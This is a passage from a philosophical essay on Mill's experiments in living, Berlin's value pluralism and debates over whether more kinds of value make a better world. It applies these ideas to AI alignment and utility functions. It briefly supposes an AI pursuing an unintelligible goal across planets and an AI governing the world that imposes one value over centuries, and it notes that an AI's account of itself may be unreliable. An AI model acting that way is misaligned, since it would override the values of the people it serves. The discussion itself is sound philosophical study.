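Going from one way of life to nine adds 0.40 to the expected best, but the next ninety add only 0.09, partly because the example puts a ceiling on how good a life can be. If worth instead has no upper limit but higher values are increasingly rare, as in an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the expected best is 1 for one trial, about 2.8 for nine and about 5.2 for 99. Each new trial still adds less than the one before, but stopping at nine would now be a serious loss. Even the gain of 0.09 in the first example could matter enormously if everyone afterwards lived by the result.

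Copies of one model add nothing to the expected best. If 99 civilizations followed only nine different models, the expected best would be 0.90 instead of 0.99. In practice a few copies would be useful, because a single success or failure might be due to luck or the harvest. They would help people measure the models they had, but would not give them a better one. If nobody could observe the results, people would have to pick at random, and the expected worth of their choice would be 0.50 however many civilizations there were.

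One civilization could also try nine ways of life in succession, and the best would again be worth 0.90 on average, but nine civilizations would find it sooner. If each trial takes a century, a single civilization lives at an average of 0.50 for nine centuries before it knows all the results, while nine civilizations do so for only one century, after which everyone could live at 0.90. Nine civilizations can also compare living examples, whereas the single civilization has to rely on records of ways of life that nobody follows any more.

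But if everyone then adopts the best way of life, the variety disappears. The other eight are worth 0.45 on average, so on these assumptions people who care only about the outcome should be glad to give them up. An argument for running trials is also an argument for acting on the results, and Mill accepts this when he says that diversity is a good until people are much better at recognizing all sides of the truth.

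This conclusion is limited because a way of life may not have the same worth for everyone. Suppose there are two types of people, and the worth of each way of life to one type is independent of its worth to the other. The best of nine trials would still be worth 0.90 on average to each type, but the same way of life would be best for both only one time in nine. If everyone adopted the first type's favourite, the second type would get 0.50 on average. With ten such types, about six of the nine ways of life would remain in use if each type adopted its own favourite. All six might still fit within one tolerant civilization, unless some of them need their own laws, schools and public purposes.

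The calculation omits another reason Mill gives for keeping ways of life that are not the best. Seeing how someone else lives can suggest a way to combine the advantages of both types and produce something better than either. The opportunities for combination grow with the number of ways of life, since nine offer 36 possible pairs and a tenth adds nine more. An inferior way of life might contain the one practice that the best one lacks. Circumstances also change, and Mill thinks a society always needs people who can point out "when what were once truths are true no longer". Both points favour continuing to experiment and remembering what people have tried, but they don't require every failed civilization to continue.

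### Who pays for the failures

Mill defends experiments in living on the assumption that the experimenter bears the risk. People may act on their opinions, he says, so long as they do it "at their own risk and peril". This condition suits an adult who gives up a career to live alone in the woods, but not a civilization, since most of its members were born into it. Cordasco, who writes on the ethics of business, describes an experiment in living as pursuing one's own projects and conception of the good in order to test one's beliefs. Neither the children at New Lanark nor the young Mill did this, because their elders chose which beliefs to test.

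Popper and Hänni distinguish moral experiments, which test whether an act is wrong, from experiments in living, which they regard as largely empirical and usually less likely to harm others. They argue that acting partly to learn whether an act is wrong can be informative only if there is a real chance that it is, so people who run many moral experiments will sometimes do wrong. They call this a "local" wrong, meaning that the act would be wrong if it yielded no information. They think moral experiments are often worthwhile despite these wrongs, because the knowledge improves later choices. Since other people also benefit from the knowledge, they conclude that society should encourage experiments and punish moral pioneers relatively lightly.

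A civilization founded on a new idea of justice would be a moral experiment as well as an experiment in living, and it could harm millions of people. In the same calculation, as the number of trials rises, the expected best approaches 1 but the expected worst approaches 0. With nine trials the worst is worth 0.10 on average, and with 99 it is worth 0.01. Real failures might be worse than this scale allows, since some lives contain more suffering than the good in them can make up for. Popper and Hänni's argument could justify a person in taking a moral risk, but the benefit to later generations is not enough to show that founders may impose a miserable life on people who never agreed to the trial.

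Mill preferred to experiment with villages rather than nations, which limits the harm because a small trial by volunteers affects fewer people and is easier to end. Involving the people who would be harmed also limits the harm, and it makes the results more reliable. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after slavery ended. Freed people contested the terms in each society, and Anderson argues that their participation always led to more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on moral argument alone. Those abolitionists had opposed slavery but were still wrong about what freedom required, and they lacked some of the former slaves' knowledge of forced labour.

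*When experiments in living go awry* argues that Mill's principles, though they are in tension, allow people to think very poorly of an experiment that goes badly but not to stop it by force. Mill applied a similar rule to a whole community in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He disliked Mormon polygamy intensely but opposed sending an expedition to suppress it, provided that the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. In his view, the freedom to leave gives others better evidence about a way of life and limits how long anyone has to endure a bad one.

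A closed civilization that cannot change lacks both protections. Popper and Hänni consider someone who will die right after giving Alice an honest opinion, with nobody watching who could learn from it. They say this person clearly should not experiment, because the information would be useless. The same reasoning applies to a civilization whose values are fixed and whose results never reach outsiders. If it turned out badly, its members would suffer for generations, and nobody could use what they had learned.

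## Berlin on real values that cannot all be combined

The calculation about the best of several attempts used a single number for the worth of each way of life. Berlin thought no such number exists, because people live by many different ultimate ends, some of these ends exclude one another, and there is no common scale for deciding which is highest. If he is right, even a perfect series of experiments in living would sometimes fail to show which way of life is best.

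Berlin explained how he came to this view in *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. He read Tolstoy and other Russian writers when he was young, and the great philosophers at Oxford. They disagreed about where to look for the right way to live, but they all assumed that every real question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Ethics would then be like a jigsaw puzzle, and anyone who had all the pieces could see what a perfect life would be.

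People can believe this without expecting to finish the puzzle. They may think humans are too weak or foolish to find the answers, as long as angels or God could know them. Hegel and Marx gave up the idea of timeless truths, but they still expected history to end in harmony.

When Berlin denied that true answers must all fit together, he meant that some good things cannot be had together, not that true statements can contradict each other. "Mercy is good" and "strict justice is good" can both be true, but a judge cannot give a thief exactly the penalty he deserves and also let him off.

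Berlin cared about this mistake because of its consequences. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, a reprint of the last section of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) blames the belief in a final harmony, more than any other belief, for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. Someone who thinks a perfect society is possible can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. But a dangerous belief may still be true, so Berlin also needed evidence that real values conflict. He found much of it in the history of ideas.

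### Civilizations with different ends

Machiavelli was the first to shake Berlin's confidence. Machiavelli wanted to revive something like the Roman Republic, which needs proud, brave citizens and leaders who know how to take power and use it. He contrasted these qualities with the Christian virtues of humility, unworldliness and acceptance of suffering, and observed that ruthless men will trample on anyone who lives by those virtues. He did not condemn the Christian virtues, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two moralities. Berlin was shocked to realize that supreme values might be incompatible.

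Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher of the early eighteenth century, described a succession of civilizations, each with its own vision of the world. He thought the Homeric Greeks were cruel, mean and oppressive to the weak, but that they created the *Iliad*, which more enlightened peoples could not have written because they no longer saw the world that way. If Vico is right, it makes no sense to treat Sophocles as a step on the way to Racine. Later in the century, the German thinker Johann Gottfried Herder went further and compared national cultures in many lands and periods. He thought each had its own centre of gravity, so a critic who judged Scandinavian sagas by the taste of Paris would miss what was good in them.

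Berlin concluded that civilizations differ in their ultimate ends as well as in their means. A monist can easily explain why desert peoples and islanders build different houses, since both want shelter, but would find it harder to name a shared end that explains why one society admires glory and another humility.

Berlin may have read too much of his own view into Machiavelli, Vico and Herder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that Machiavelli recognized only two moralities, and other scholars point out that Vico and Herder professed belief in a higher unity behind the variety. The American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht had already set out a very similar view, which he called pluralism, in 1920 and 1921. None of this matters much to the argument, which depends on whether the values conflict.

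Some of these conflicts may be less permanent than others. Vico's claim about the *Iliad* is causal and rests on a single case. Perhaps a gentler people could have written the poem in other circumstances. Wealth and longer lives might also remove many ordinary conflicts, since a person with three hundred healthy years could be a surgeon and then a concert pianist. But no technology would let someone live spontaneously and follow a detailed plan at the same moment. Berlin calls it "a conceptual truth" that some great goods cannot live together. He also appeals to ordinary experience, which can show that values have always clashed but not that they must. The conceptual claim is most convincing when fully honoring one value means withholding the other, as with the judge and the thief.

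Values that exclude each other within one society can still exist in different societies. A republic of proud soldiers and a commonwealth of humble believers could exist on separate continents. This connects Berlin's view to the case for many civilizations, though showing that a world with both is better than a world with one takes a further argument. Some conflicting values don't need separate societies, since a person who lives for art and another who lives for family can be neighbours under the same laws.

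The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of whether a culture is a collection of separate values or a whole with a value of its own, which Berlin left unsettled. He sometimes wrote as if it were a whole, as when he said that the ways the Portuguese eat, dance and make their laws resemble one another more than they resemble what Germans do. If a culture's value lies in separate ends, other societies could adopt them one at a time. But if it lies in the whole, a world that kept Portuguese cooking in one place and Portuguese law in another would still have lost something.

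In a 1994 letter quoted in the same entry, Berlin wrote that "One culture cannot be allowed to crush another." He sympathized with Herder, who had condemned Rome for extinguishing the cultures of Asia Minor and complained that we know nothing about the Cappadocians, who might have contributed something valuable. The letter is about conquest, and in it Berlin does not say what we should think if the Cappadocians had gladly become Romans.

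### Four separate claims

Berlin's thesis combines four claims that are easy to confuse, though a person could accept any one of them and still disagree with him. He holds that there are several basic values and that they are objective. He also holds that some of them are incompatible, so nobody can fully realize them together, and that some are incommensurable, so they have no common measure and no general rule settles their conflicts.

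| Claim | What a person who accepts it could still believe |
|---|---|
| There are several basic values | A fixed exchange rate holds between them |
| Values are objective | Pleasure is the only one |
| Some values are incompatible | One of them always takes priority |
| Some values are incommensurable | They never happen to conflict |

Incompatibility and incommensurability are relations between values, so if either exists, there must be more than one value. Otherwise, none of the four claims entails another. In particular, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether values are plural is a separate question from whether they are objective.

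Hard choices alone are therefore poor evidence for pluralism. A hedonist with one free evening has to choose between a concert and a dinner, though he values both only for the pleasure they give. If he picks the dinner and it gives him more pleasure, he has missed only a smaller amount of the same good. But a judge who pardons a thief has given up justice, and an even more merciful pardon would not make up for it. A monist has trouble explaining this kind of loss.

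Incommensurability comes in three strengths, which the same entry calls weak, moderate and radical. On the weak version, people cannot measure values in amounts but can still rank them in a fixed order of importance. On the moderate version, there is no such order or master scale, but people can still judge sensibly between values in a particular case. On the radical version, people cannot compare values at all, and a choice between them is a leap that Berlin sometimes called "plumping".

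Berlin goes beyond the weak version, and some of his dramatic passages suggest the radical one. But the moderate version fits his practical advice much better. In the 1988 address he recommends trade-offs, says that claims differ in force from one situation to another, and puts the avoidance of extreme suffering first. He also suspects that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not. This advice would make little sense if nobody could compare values.

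The moderate version also allows some comparisons between civilizations, but not a complete ranking of them. Someone who holds it can say that Athens under Pericles was better than a regime that took away its people's liberty and gave them no order, art or food in return.

### Pluralism and relativism

Critics have often taken Berlin for a relativist, someone who thinks values hold only for the people or cultures that accept them. AI researchers sometimes define pluralism this way too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of research on making AI systems act on human values, describes pluralism as the recognition that values are culturally relative.

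Berlin rejected this description. In his example, a relativist says that I prefer coffee, you prefer champagne, and there is nothing more to discuss. *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (Berlin, 1998), an extract from his last essay, gives a harsher version in which one person favours kindness and another prefers concentration camps. Berlin thought relativism was false because people can imagine their way into values they do not share, as modern readers do with Plato, and see how a human being might find fulfilment in them. He called such values objective because pursuing them is part of what it is to be human.

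Imaginative understanding does not separate the two views as neatly as Berlin hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that I can easily understand your taste for black coffee even if it is only a taste. Berlin needs a stronger kind of understanding, in which I recognize that your value also has some claim on me, as your taste in coffee does not. A father who stays with his family may feel the force of Gauguin's decision to put painting first and still give more weight to his children.

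People can understand a value without accepting how others act on it. Berlin says he can see how people with enough false beliefs became Nazis, but he finds their values detestable and thinks others had to fight them, by war if necessary. He also believes that societies share a moral minimum, which leaves no room for compromise over slavery, ritual murder or torture for pleasure.

*The One and the Many*, an article in the magazine *First Things*, raises a harder objection. If we must simply choose among several "true" moralities, it is unclear what "true" could mean except "true for you" and "true for me". Berlin can answer that courage and humility are good for everyone, including people who choose to live by only one of them. A woman who enters a convent can still believe that family life is good, and her choice has no effect on whether it is.

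Still, she might ask which life she ought to choose, all things considered. Berlin's view implies that this question sometimes has no single true answer for anyone, which is a real drawback. But this differs from relativism, which holds that the answer varies from one person or culture to another.

Relativism and pluralism would also lead to different advice. Suppose a young man asks an AI system whether to leave his village for a career or stay to look after his parents. A relativist designer would have the system find out which culture he belongs to and apply that culture's norms. A pluralist designer would want it to explain that both loyalty and self-development have a claim on him, whatever his neighbours think, and that either choice involves a loss.

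### Whether the ranking exists but nobody knows it

A monist can accept all of Berlin's examples and still deny that any values are incommensurable. Two heaps of sand may look equally heavy to everyone although one weighs more. Perhaps liberty and order likewise have a common measure that a mind much better than ours could find.

Berlin wrote in 1958 that certain answers are impossible in principle, even in a world of "wholly good and rational men and wholly clear ideas". In 1988 he added that anyone who promises a perfect world in which our values no longer conflict must mean something else by the words we use for those values.

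Neither reply is enough. A correct answer may exist even if nobody can be certain of it. Berlin's point about the meaning of words supports the claim that complete liberty and complete equality exclude each other, but a monist can accept this and still insist that one mixture of the two is best.

Later philosophers often use a test based on small improvements. Suppose you cannot say whether a society like republican Rome is better than one like a medieval monastery. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to Rome, such as one more public bath, would make Rome better. Most people find that the bath does not settle the matter, so they cannot have thought the two exactly equal. But the test does not refute the monist, because people may simply not know which society is better, just as someone who can't tell which of two heaps of sand is heavier won't find out by adding a grain to one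 of them.

The comparison with sand has a different weakness. We know what it means for one heap to be heavier and how to measure it. But if the judge already knows everything about the thief and everything that would follow from either sentence, it is hard to say what further fact could show whether mercy or justice matters more. A monist could name one, such as the total amount of pleasure, but would then have to show that nothing else counts. Or the monist could say that one ranking is correct and nothing explains why, which is possible but gives nobody a reason to believe in the ranking.

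The objection therefore leaves Berlin's view unproven but still more plausible than the alternative, at least for some conflicts. A better-informed mind might one day remove the difficulty if it comes from ignorance, but if the values have no common measure, more intelligence would only make it clearer what we give up with each choice.

### The human horizon

Berlin thought there were many values but not infinitely many. In the 1988 address he imagines meeting people who worship trees only because they are made of wood. They do not think the trees are divine or symbols of fertility, or that the grove is sacred to Athena. When he asks why they worship the trees, they reply "Because it is wood" and say no more. Berlin says he does not know what they mean. The end they pursue lies beyond what he calls the human horizon, because he cannot conceive what it would be like to live by it.

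The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of Berlin's examples, a man who sticks pins into people because he enjoys piercing resilient surfaces, and who takes no interest in the pain. We could understand a sadist's motive while condemning it, but this man's motive baffles us.

In his last essay Berlin says that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". These numbers are only illustrative. If a civilization could adopt any combination of 26 values, there would be 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. If it instead held all 26 and ranked them by importance, there would be about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders. Many of these value systems would be unlivable or almost identical, but a finite list still does little to limit how many different civilizations there could be. A small number of civilizations might nevertheless be enough for each value to be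 upheld in at least one of them.

Berlin never applied the horizon to machines, but the wood-worshippers are a useful model. An AI might cover one planet after another with a particular arrangement of crystals, for no reason beyond the arrangement itself. It would not find the crystals beautiful or use them to learn anything. No human being could see what there is to live for in that, so the AI's goal would fall outside the horizon. Berlin's pluralism gives no reason to regard a civilization of such machines as one more way of realizing human values.

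An AI shaped by human culture might be different. If it pursued knowledge, or cared about keeping its promises, people could understand these ends because they live by them too. The test is whether people can understand the end, whatever its origin. An AI trained on human writing could still have a goal that makes no sense to anyone, and a creature from another planet might love its young in a way we would recognize at once. Relying on what an AI says about itself would be risky, since a system trained on human writing can produce a human-sounding reason for almost anything. Berlin's account also applies only to beings who really have ends, and whether a given AI does is a separate question.

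The case of remote descendants is harder because they might cross the horizon gradually. Each generation could understand its parents and its children, but the thousandth might have ends that the first could not understand. Berlin does not say whose understanding counts. He did recognize that people acquire new values. In the same essay he says that sincerity, and the idea that variety is good, became values only with the Romantic movement. Before then, a Catholic thought a Protestant's sincerity only made his error more dangerous.

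This history can fit with a finite list of values if the new ones were always values that human beings could have come to understand. But it also means nobody can treat the values people recognize now as the complete list. A ruler who had fixed Europe's values in 1600 would have left out sincerity without knowing anything was missing.

It is unclear whether the horizon limits what is valuable or only what we can recognize as valuable. When Berlin explains objectivity, he ties values to human nature, which suggests that nothing beyond the horizon is a value. He is more cautious about the wood-worshippers, saying he cannot even call their values subjective because he cannot conceive of such a life. Here he seems to be saying only that he does not understand them, which leaves open whether there is anything to understand.

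The cautious reading is easier to defend. Something could matter even if humans can't understand it, just as music has value that a dog can't appreciate. But the cautious reading gives us no reason to create or preserve an unintelligible civilization, because we couldn't tell it apart from a worthless one. At most it gives us a reason to hesitate before destroying one. If the wood-worshippers can suffer, that is another reason to hesitate, because their suffering matters whether or not anyone understands their religion.

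### One utility function or several

Many plans for aligning AI with human values assume that a utility function can represent those values. In *The Specification Trap*, which first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

A utility function assigns a number u(x) to every possible outcome x, and x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other, a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. If there is even one pair in which neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good, no single utility function can represent the ranking correctly.

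But the absence of a common scale is not enough to produce such a pair. Suppose a wise judge compares three civilizations without any formula and ranks them consistently. We can assign them the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and those numbers are a utility function, although they measure only rank. So the moderate version of incommensurability is compatible with a utility function if good judgment would always rank the options consistently. Spizzirri's conclusion requires cases in which even perfect judgment would not rank them. Berlin probably believed in such cases, since he says there is "no clear reply" to the question of how to choose between great goods. If they exist, the claim about a single function is correct.

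Mathematics can still represent plural values. Economists have doubted for decades that people must be able to rank everything. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, thought this assumption "very dubious". One alternative uses a set of utility functions, where x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. If x scores higher on one function and y scores higher on another, the pair has no ranking.

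Machiavelli's choice is an example. Suppose we can score societies for valour and for charity, and reasonable people give each value between 30 and 70 per cent of the total weight. The last two columns show the weighted scores at the two extremes.

| Society | Valour | Charity | Score with 70% on valour | Score with 70% on charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman republic | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Roman republic with better poor relief | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
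| Christian commonwealth | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Tyranny | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The republic and the commonwealth are unranked because each comes out ahead on one set of weights. Poor relief improves the republic but still does not place it above the commonwealth, which is the pattern the test of small improvements is meant to detect. The tyranny is worse than all the others on both sets of weights, even though it has slightly more valour than the commonwealth. The set of functions therefore leaves some pairs unranked but still ranks others. Berlin might reasonably object that the scores and the limits of 30 and 70 per cent are too precise, since a larger or smaller range of weights would change which pairs have a ranking.

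The method works for any incomplete ranking that is consistent, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. For each outcome z, there is a function that gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then x scores at least as high as y on every function. Otherwise, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. Together the functions reproduce the ranking exactly, including which pairs it leaves unranked.

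Gambles are more difficult, because each function must also value a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues show that a ranking must then satisfy further conditions, including a form of continuity, which rules out certain sudden jumps as probabilities change. To their surprise, continuity does not guarantee a suitable set of functions when the range of options is complicated enough, though it does in simpler cases, including any with a finite number of basic outcomes.

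*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply preference data for AI training generally have to pick one of two options and cannot answer that the options are incomparable. A system trained on such data may learn a complete ranking that those people never had. Developers could partly correct this by letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

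Spizzirri accepts that a system can represent several values without putting them on one scale. He thinks the problem returns when the system has to act, because it must then choose one policy. He objects to all three ways it could do this: a hidden weighting brings back the common scale, an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to follow human values, and asking people about every decision is impractical.

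This reasoning is hasty, because human beings face the same situation. Berlin says we are "doomed to choose", and someone who chooses one of two unranked goods has not shown that it is better. If pluralism is true, choosing either one is not a mistake. An AI could also ask people about the few large questions, such as what kind of society to live in, and settle the routine ones itself.

Spizzirri's worry is more serious for a system that makes the same kind of choice many times. A person who prefers order to liberty mainly shapes their own life. But if an AI that governed the world always broke ties in favour of order, after a few centuries the result would look the same as if the AI had ranked order above liberty from the start.

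It would not have to break ties that way. An AI with the values in the table could forbid the tyranny, let some peoples found republics and others Christian commonwealths, and protect anyone who wanted to move between them. Value pluralism does not require these societies to have separate armies or rival AIs, so a single AI-run order could also be pluralist.

Somebody would still have to decide which functions belong in the set, and a set that nobody could revise would exclude any value people had yet to discover. Spizzirri sees the main danger as arising when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, and this can happen with a set of functions as much as with a single one.

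## The argument that more kinds of value make a better world

If some real values exclude others, every society goes without something good. Showing that the world is better when another society lives by the missing values takes a further argument. The British philosopher Bernard Williams supplied one in 1978, in his introduction to *Concepts and Categories*, a volume of Berlin's essays. He wrote that if many genuine values compete, the more a society favours one of them, the more of the others it neglects or suppresses, and he concluded that "more, to this extent, must mean better." In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* (2006), the political theorist George Crowder builds on this remark. He argues that pluralists must take the moral force of every human good seriously, so they should prefer societies that make room for more of these goods.

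Williams relies on Berlin's view that extra justice can't always make up for a lack of mercy. The phrase "to this extent" limits his claim: having more values counts in a society's favour, though other things may count against it. In the same introduction he warned that some values "become very pale in too much pluralistic company", which Boutland (2017) quotes in a thesis on attempts to derive liberalism from pluralism. Roman masters who waited on their slaves during the festival of Saturnalia added equality to their society's values, but only in a very pale form.

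### Crowder's principle and the need for coherence

Crowder starts from goods that are valuable for their own sake as components of human well-being. None is inherently superior to the others, so he thinks people have reason to pursue them all. Boutland quotes Crowder's 2007 conclusion that pluralism commits us to promoting "as many goods as possible in a given situation". Crowder supports this with an analogy to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, in which she judges societies by what their members can do and be. A society is better if it fosters a wider range of capabilities, and Crowder thinks it is better still if its members can interpret each capability in several ways.

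Crowder used to reject arguments of this kind. In a 1994 article he wrote that pluralism gave "no positive assistance" to the case for liberalism. He examined six values that might connect the two, including diversity, and repeatedly objected that, for a pluralist, such a value is only one among others. Berlin and Williams replied in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994) that a pluralist can think variety is especially important without thinking it overrides everything else. Crowder's view had begun to shift by 1996, and in a 2002 book he argued that pluralists should endorse liberalism. In *The Problem of Value Pluralism* (2020), he still derives a norm of value diversity from the concept of pluralism itself. Neal discusses the argument from diversity at length in *The Path Between Value Pluralism and Liberal Political Order* (2009) and doubts it. But as Neal points out, it is only one of several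 arguments Crowder uses, and Crowder's liberalism could therefore survive without it.

No society can pursue every good fully at once, so Crowder adds a requirement of coherence. A good society lets its members pursue the widest possible range of ends, unless practical circumstances give good reasons to narrow it. A village that needs everyone for the harvest has a good reason to postpone its festivals. Ranking piety above enjoyment in all circumstances is not a good reason for a government to ban them, since pluralists deny that any such ranking is correct. Crowder thinks his principle rules out theocracy, absolute monarchy, fascism and state communism, which allow too few values. It also rules out any order in which no norms take priority, because that order would collapse when values clashed.

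Dimova-Cookson (2021), reviewing *The Problem of Value Pluralism*, reports that Crowder's opponents ask why a society should want many options rather than a few good ones. Crowder answers that nobody can be certain which options are good, and that the demand for many options is a reason to oppose authoritarian governments that permit only a few. Both answers are sensible, but they change the argument, because the first, which Mill could have given, depends on our ignorance, and the second depends on the danger of letting rulers restrict the options. Williams's remark should hold even if everyone knew which values were real and had nothing to fear from their rulers.

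### Moore's three value systems

In his 2009 essay *Pluralism, Relativism and Liberalism*, Matthew Moore argues that this reasoning contradicts the pluralism it starts from. He compares three value systems. A contains one real value and one spurious one, B contains two real values, and C contains three. Moore agrees that B and C are better than A but denies that C is better than B. In his view, ranking them by how many real values they contain makes the number of values the supreme value, and pluralists say there is no supreme value. Moore also accuses pluralists of relativism, but his objection to the ranking does not depend on that charge.

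Whether Moore is right depends on which values the systems contain. Suppose B's values are courage and kindness, C's are courage, kindness and knowledge, and people in C are just as brave and kind as people in B. Then C is better in one way and worse in none. The reason to prefer C is that it adds knowledge, not that it has more values. Under the weighting method used to compare Rome with the Christian commonwealth, C comes out ahead on every set of weights that gives knowledge any weight, so nobody has to rank the three values against one another to see that C is better.

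But suppose C's three values are art, knowledge and piety, while B keeps courage and kindness. If each of the five values may carry between 10 and 60 per cent of the total weight, B's share can range from 20 to 70 per cent, and C gets the rest, so the two systems are unranked. A pluralist who preferred C simply because it has three values rather than two would make the mistake that Moore describes.

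Moore might insist that the argument relies on the number of values even when C contains everything in B, but this is hard to maintain. A society that realizes kindness is surely better than one that realizes no real value, and the reason is kindness. If its people then become brave without becoming less kind, their courage is a reason of the same sort. Moore would have to explain why a real value counts in a society's favour when the society has no others, but not when it already has one or two.

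The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* distinguishes two kinds of pluralist. Foundational pluralists think there are several values at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralists think that people choose among several values, but that these matter because they contribute to one deeper value. If someone said that kindness matters because it makes the world more diverse, diversity would be the deeper value, and Moore's objection would succeed. Someone who says that kindness matters in itself, and that a world without it therefore lacks something, does not make diversity the deeper value.

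Boutland answers Moore differently, by adding more values to the list. Courage and honesty are parts of a person's life, whereas tolerance and the rule of law are qualities of states and institutions. One could count diversity among these political values and use it to judge societies, without it competing for a place in anyone's life. But political values conflict too, and Moore could ask why diversity should outweigh, say, public order. The answer based on knowledge avoids this question because it does not count diversity as an additional value.

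That answer works only if a society gains the new value without losing any of the others, which is rare. People who build libraries have less time for their neighbours. If C is more learned than B but a little less kind, there may again be no way to rank the two. Williams's remark still holds, since the extra value counts for something. Crowder's instruction to promote as many goods as possible is harder to defend, because each addition may weaken the goods a society already has.

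### Talisse's museums

The philosopher Robert Talisse doubts that Williams can justify calling a society with more values "better". If it is better because it gives people more liberty, then liberty has become the supreme value. Talisse also challenges the idea that it is better simply because it contains more goods. In an example Boutland recounts, he compares a museum that contains only the most important Impressionist paintings with a much larger one that covers the whole history of art. Talisse says we can call the larger museum better only if we have already decided what museums are for, such as showing visitors how art developed.

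Talisse's two museums differ in too many ways to settle the point. Suppose instead that the Impressionist museum keeps all its paintings and adds a room of Vermeers. We don't need a theory of museums to say that it has gained something. But some visitors may love the museum because it shows only one movement, and the new room would spoil that. The Vermeers might be better in a second museum across the street. If societies are like this, some values need a society of their own, and his example becomes a reason to have several societies rather than one that tries to include everything.

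Talisse also objects that the argument makes what he calls an error of scope. Many different values can each help someone flourish, but it does not follow that people can flourish only where many values are available. He compares the error to Aristotle's claim that because every activity aims at some good, there is one good at which all activities aim. Crowder responds to a related complaint, that he derives a value from a fact. He says he starts from the value judgement that these goods contribute to human well-being.

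This reply does not correct the error of scope. A fisherman may live very well by three or four values and never miss the rest. If everyone in a society lived as well as he does, an additional value might not improve anybody's life. A defender of Williams would have to say that more kinds of value can make a world better even if they make nobody in it better off. Many people feel that something would be missing from a world where everyone was happy and nobody cared about beauty. But a utilitarian would deny this, and the plurality of values does not prove the utilitarian wrong.

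Talisse also holds that further argument or information could resolve some conflicts between values that are undecidable at present. Resolving them would not necessarily weaken the case for variety. Learning that justice generally outranks mercy would not show that mercy is worthless, and a world without mercy would still lack something valuable. The case would be weaker if people learned that mercy was not a real value, or that enough justice could make up for its absence.

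### Six values in two civilizations

Williams and Crowder wrote about what a single society should contain. We can extend their argument to civilizations by imagining a world with three pairs of real values: glory and humility, tradition and innovation, and solidarity and self-reliance. In this world, no civilization can fully realize both values in a pair, but values from different pairs are compatible. Each civilization can therefore fully realize three values, one from each pair, and eight combinations are possible.

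If the only existing civilization has chosen glory, tradition and solidarity, the benefit of a second depends on what it chooses.

| Choices of the second civilization | New values | Values in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Glory, tradition, solidarity | 0 | 3 |
| Humility, tradition, solidarity | 1 | 4 |
| Humility, innovation, solidarity | 2 | 5 |
| Humility, innovation, self-reliance | 3 | 6 |

Two complementary civilizations realize all six values. A third adds no new value, whatever it chooses.

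In general, the number of civilizations needed to realize every value is the smallest number of groups we can sort the values into so that no two values in a group conflict. Each civilization can then realize one group. Mathematicians call this problem graph colouring. If we draw a dot for each value and a line between any two that conflict, the number of civilizations needed is the fewest colours we can use on the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour.

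| Pattern of conflict | Conflicts | Fewest civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Six values in three separate pairs | 3 | 2 |
| Six values in two camps of three, each excluding the whole opposite camp | 9 | 2 |
| Three values, each excluding the other two | 3 | 3 |
| Five values in a ring, each excluding its two neighbours | 5 | 3 |
| Six values, each excluding all the others | 15 | 6 |

The number of civilizations needed depends more on how the conflicts are arranged than on how many there are. The two camps have nine conflicts but need only two civilizations, while three mutually exclusive values have three conflicts and need three. The ring also needs three, because if we assign its values alternately to two groups, the fifth value conflicts with a member of each.

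A long list of values does not necessarily require many civilizations either. If no value conflicts with more than three others, four civilizations are enough. We can place the values one at a time, and since each conflicts with at most three already placed, at least one of the four civilizations will have no value that conflicts with it. Even 122 values, one of the figures Berlin gave for illustration, would fit into four civilizations on this assumption.

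Some conflicts involve more than two values. A treasury might be able to pay for any two of a great army, great universities and great cathedrals, but not for all three. The rule still works if we count the three together as a conflict, so that no group may contain all three.

Deciding what counts as one value is harder. A monk's humility before God and a scientist's humility before the evidence could be two values or two versions of one. Boutland takes Williams to favour more combinations of values as well as more values. If every combination counted, all eight possible civilizations in the example would add something. But combinations count only if a way of life has a value as a whole, beyond the values it combines. Berlin left that question open, and Williams's remark doesn't settle it.

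The rule also assumes that someone coordinates the civilizations. If their founders chose at random from each pair, two civilizations would realize all six values only one time in eight. It would take seven civilizations to have a 95 per cent chance of realizing all six, and still more if the founders imitated one another.

A more serious difficulty concerns what the second civilization replaces. Suppose the world has room for two civilizations of equal size. Two copies of the first would contain twice as much glory as a complementary pair, but no humility. The complementary pair is therefore better in three ways and worse in three ways, and the earlier answer to Moore no longer applies, because choosing it means losing something. To prefer the complementary pair, a pluralist must also claim that gaining a new kind of value matters more than gaining more of an existing kind.

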